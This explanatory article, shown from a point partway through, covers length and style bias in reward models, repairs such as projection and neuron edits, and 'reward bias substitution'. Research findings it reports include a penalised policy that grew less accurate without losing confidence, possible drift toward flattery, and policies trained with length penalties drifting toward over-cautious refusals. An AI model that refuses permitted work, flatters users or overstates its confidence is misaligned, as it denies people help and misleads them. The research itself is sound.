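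The weights computed on a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model also worked on the 2-billion and 27-billion-parameter versions, and partly on a Llama model. However, the researchers used RM-Bench both to set the targets and to score the results, and they didn't train a policy.

### Strong reward models that penalise wordiness

Selecting training data carefully can also overcorrect for length. The second generation of Skywork reward models was trained on 26 million preference pairs, selected from a pool of 40 million partly to remove the preference for length. Fein and colleagues later included three of these models in a test on school mathematics, in which several newer reward models sometimes preferred a concise wrong answer to a wordy correct one.

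Mathematics makes this test possible because a correct solution can be short or long. The test allows a reward model to consider length, since a teacher might reasonably prefer the shorter solution to a school problem, but extra words shouldn't make a correct solution score below a wrong one.

### Editing the network's internal features

Fein and colleagues reduced the error in both directions with a single edit to the trained network. Before a reward model outputs a score, it has turned the prompt and answer into a long list of numbers, $\mathbf{h}$. The researchers averaged these lists over wordy correct solutions, subtracted the average over concise ones, and scaled the result to length 1. This gives a direction, $\mathbf{p}$, that stands for wordiness. They then removed it from every new answer:

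$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - (\mathbf{p}^\top \mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{p}$$

If the score is a weighted sum of the numbers in $\mathbf{h}$, the edit is equivalent to adding a length penalty based on the network's own measure of wordiness. The size and sign of the penalty depend on how the network weighted that measure, so the same procedure can help both a model that favours long answers and one that penalises them.

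On RewardBench 2, a broad test of reward models, the edit reduced an older model's correlation between score and length from 0.61 to 0.07. For Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the models that penalised wordy solutions, the correlation rose slightly, from 0.27 to 0.31. Average accuracy across five models fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. When each model picked the best of 64 answers, the edited version's picks won more than half of the length-controlled comparisons for four of the five models.

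Not every bias corresponds to a single direction. When the researchers tried the same edit on the tendency to agree with the user, they could not reduce agreement with mistaken users without trade-offs, such as less agreement with users who were right.

Shinoda and colleagues edit individual neurons instead. They look for neurons whose activity rises or falls with any of five features: length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text and words repeated from the prompt. When the model scores an answer, they set each of these neurons to its median activity. This affects fewer than 2% of the network's neurons, mostly in its early layers.

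### The same trade-off on one benchmark

The next table shows RM-Bench accuracy for several repairs. The FsfairX results come from Shinoda and colleagues, and the Gemma results from Wang and colleagues.

| Reward model | Repair | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | None | 88.4% | 75.7% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| FsfairX | Length penalty | 82.4% | 77.1% | 59.6% | 73.0% |
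| FsfairX | Calibration | 59.6% | 74.1% | 80.1% | 71.3% |
| FsfairX | Neuron edits | 89.0% | 75.7% | 49.0% | 71.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | None | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 66.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Reweighting, version 1 | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 66.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Reweighting, version 2 | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 68.6% |

A reward model that ignored style would do about equally well on all three kinds of pair. Most of the repairs moved the models in that direction, but the gains on Hard pairs were largely offset by losses on Easy ones, and no average rose by more than 1.7 points. The repairs changed how much style counts without making the models much better at recognising a right answer. Calibration overcorrected FsfairX, which became more accurate when the wrong answer had the richer style than when the right answer did.

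The neuron edits avoided the trade-off on FsfairX mainly because they changed very little. With DPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, they raised the length-controlled win rate from 37.8% to 39.5% and the ordinary win rate from 49.7% to 51.2%, while answers were almost as long as before.

### When a repair moves the bias

All of these methods target length or a short list of features. Lamparth and colleagues warn of "reward bias substitution", in which correcting for one feature can shift training toward a correlated feature that the reward model also overvalues.

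To classify a repair, they compare a policy trained with the original reward model to one trained with the repaired model. They check whether true quality or any irrelevant feature other than the targeted one changed.

| True quality | No other irrelevant feature changed | Another irrelevant feature changed |
|---|---|---|
| Rose | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stayed the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
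| Fell | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

The outcome can also depend on the data used to fit the correction. For the same reward model, a correction fitted to human votes may have a different outcome from one fitted to an LLM judge's votes.

### Why a fixed test set can't tell the difference

Developers usually check a repaired reward model on a fixed set of answers. Lamparth and colleagues proved that no score computed from such a set can always distinguish a successful repair from substitution or overcorrection, even if the set includes the true quality of every answer.

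Their proof uses a simple example. The reward model adds up length, confidence and quality, although only quality matters, and the repair removes length from the sum. In the test set, the three features are uncorrelated. In the answers of the model that the developer is about to train, they may not be. With bell-shaped features of equal spread and the usual KL penalty, the repair changes the trained policy's averages by

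$$\Delta_{\text{confidence}} = -\frac{\rho_{LC}}{\beta}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{quality}} = -\frac{\rho_{LQ}}{\beta}$$

where $\rho_{LC}$ and $\rho_{LQ}$ are the correlations of length with confidence and with quality in the starting model's answers. The table gives four possible starting models, with $\beta = 1$.

| $\rho_{LC}$ | $\rho_{LQ}$ | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
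| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | 0.3 | +0.5 | −0.3 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

In the third row, the model's longer answers tend to be more hedged and somewhat better. Once length earns no reward, the policy writes fewer of them, so its answers become more confident and worse. The test set and both reward models are identical in all four rows, so every test score is identical too. (In the published proof, length and confidence are positively correlated, so confidence falls instead of rising. The definition counts a change in either direction.)

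The theorem shows only that such cases exist, so fixed tests may still be useful. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment in which RewardBench accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with how well a reward model picked answers, and 0.61 with the results of reinforcement learning. A developer can also estimate the outcome from a test set of the starting model's own answers, but the estimate becomes unreliable if training leads to answers that the starting model rarely writes.

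### A length penalty that made a model overconfident

Lamparth and colleagues then looked for substitution in real training. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B as the reward model, subtracting $\lambda$ points from the reward for every 100 tokens. They set $\lambda$ to 0, 4 and 8, and did four 600-step training runs at each value.

Afterwards, the policies answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, and open-ended trivia questions from TriviaQA. They also gave a probability that each trivia answer was correct. Calibration error is the typical gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. The last row gives the chance that a correct answer had higher stated confidence than a wrong one, so 0.5 would mean that confidence did not help distinguish correct answers from wrong ones.

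| | Before training | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 4$ | $\lambda = 8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Trivia accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Confidence separates right from wrong | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

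The penalty shortened answers as intended and didn't affect multiple-choice accuracy. At $\lambda = 8$, though, the policy's accuracy on trivia questions fell by 15 points, while its confidence rose slightly. Training without the penalty caused no such change. At $\lambda = 4$, the shifts in accuracy and confidence were small enough to be due to chance. A standard test for flattery, which measures how often a model abandons its answer when the user objects, showed no significant change at either value of $\lambda$.

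The link to confidence is plausible because reward models tend to give hedged answers lower scores. In Fein and colleagues' tests, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer opened with an expression of uncertainty. Hedges also add length, so a length penalty further encourages the policy to drop them.

But most of the overconfidence came from lower accuracy. Stated confidence rose by only 4 points, and the researchers didn't check whether the reward model scored the trained policy higher for it. The penalty might have damaged recall in some other way. The size of the accuracy loss is also uncertain, since the 95% interval for trivia accuracy at $\lambda = 8$ runs from 29% to 52%. The experiment covers one small policy, one reward model and one set of prompts, and a single LLM judge marked the trivia answers.

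Other features could also take length's place. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 answers that eight models gave to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, after controlling for the model and the post. A length penalty might therefore favour flattery, although the finding is only a correlation and the training experiment found no such effect. In another group's earlier experiment, policies trained with a length penalty seemed to drift toward over-cautious refusals.

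### Thirty published repairs

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on reducing bias in preference learning. None reported enough to show that a method had removed a bias without shifting it elsewhere or overcorrecting.

Five works found that quality fell in at least one setting. Two of the five, Huang's calibration and Fein's edit, are included because of Lamparth's own tests, in which Fein's edit still improved results for four of five reward models. (Fein and Lamparth worked on both papers.) Another twelve reported better results from the trained policy but did not track a stated set of other irrelevant features. The remaining thirteen did not isolate or measure the repair's effect on the policy's quality.

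No surveyed work measured the trained policy's confidence. A repair that raises win rates may well be a success, but the published results can't rule out a loss like the one in the trivia experiment, which would not have shown up in multiple-choice accuracy alone.

### Testing the policy as well as the reward model

The proposed remedy is to test what the repaired reward model does to a policy:

1. Use the original and the repaired reward model to train the same starting model briefly, or to pick the best of many answers.
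2. Measure the quality of the resulting answers in a way that doesn't depend on either reward model.
3. Measure at least length, confidence and sycophancy in those answers, including the features that the repair did not target.
4. Repeat the test with a starting model from a different family.
5. Report how widely the reward model's scores are spread before and after the repair.

The last step matters because a length correction can shrink all the scores. Halving them leaves every ranking the same but has the same effect on training as doubling the KL penalty $\beta$, so the policy changes less. Answers could then come out shorter only because the training was weaker.

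If quality falls, the developer can apply only a fraction of the correction and try again. If quality improves at some fraction, the full correction was too strong. If no fraction helps, length probably reflected real differences in quality.

These tests cover only the features someone thought to measure. A developer who tracks length, confidence and sycophancy can still miss a shift toward refusals. Lamparth and colleagues advise claiming only "no substitution within the measured panel".
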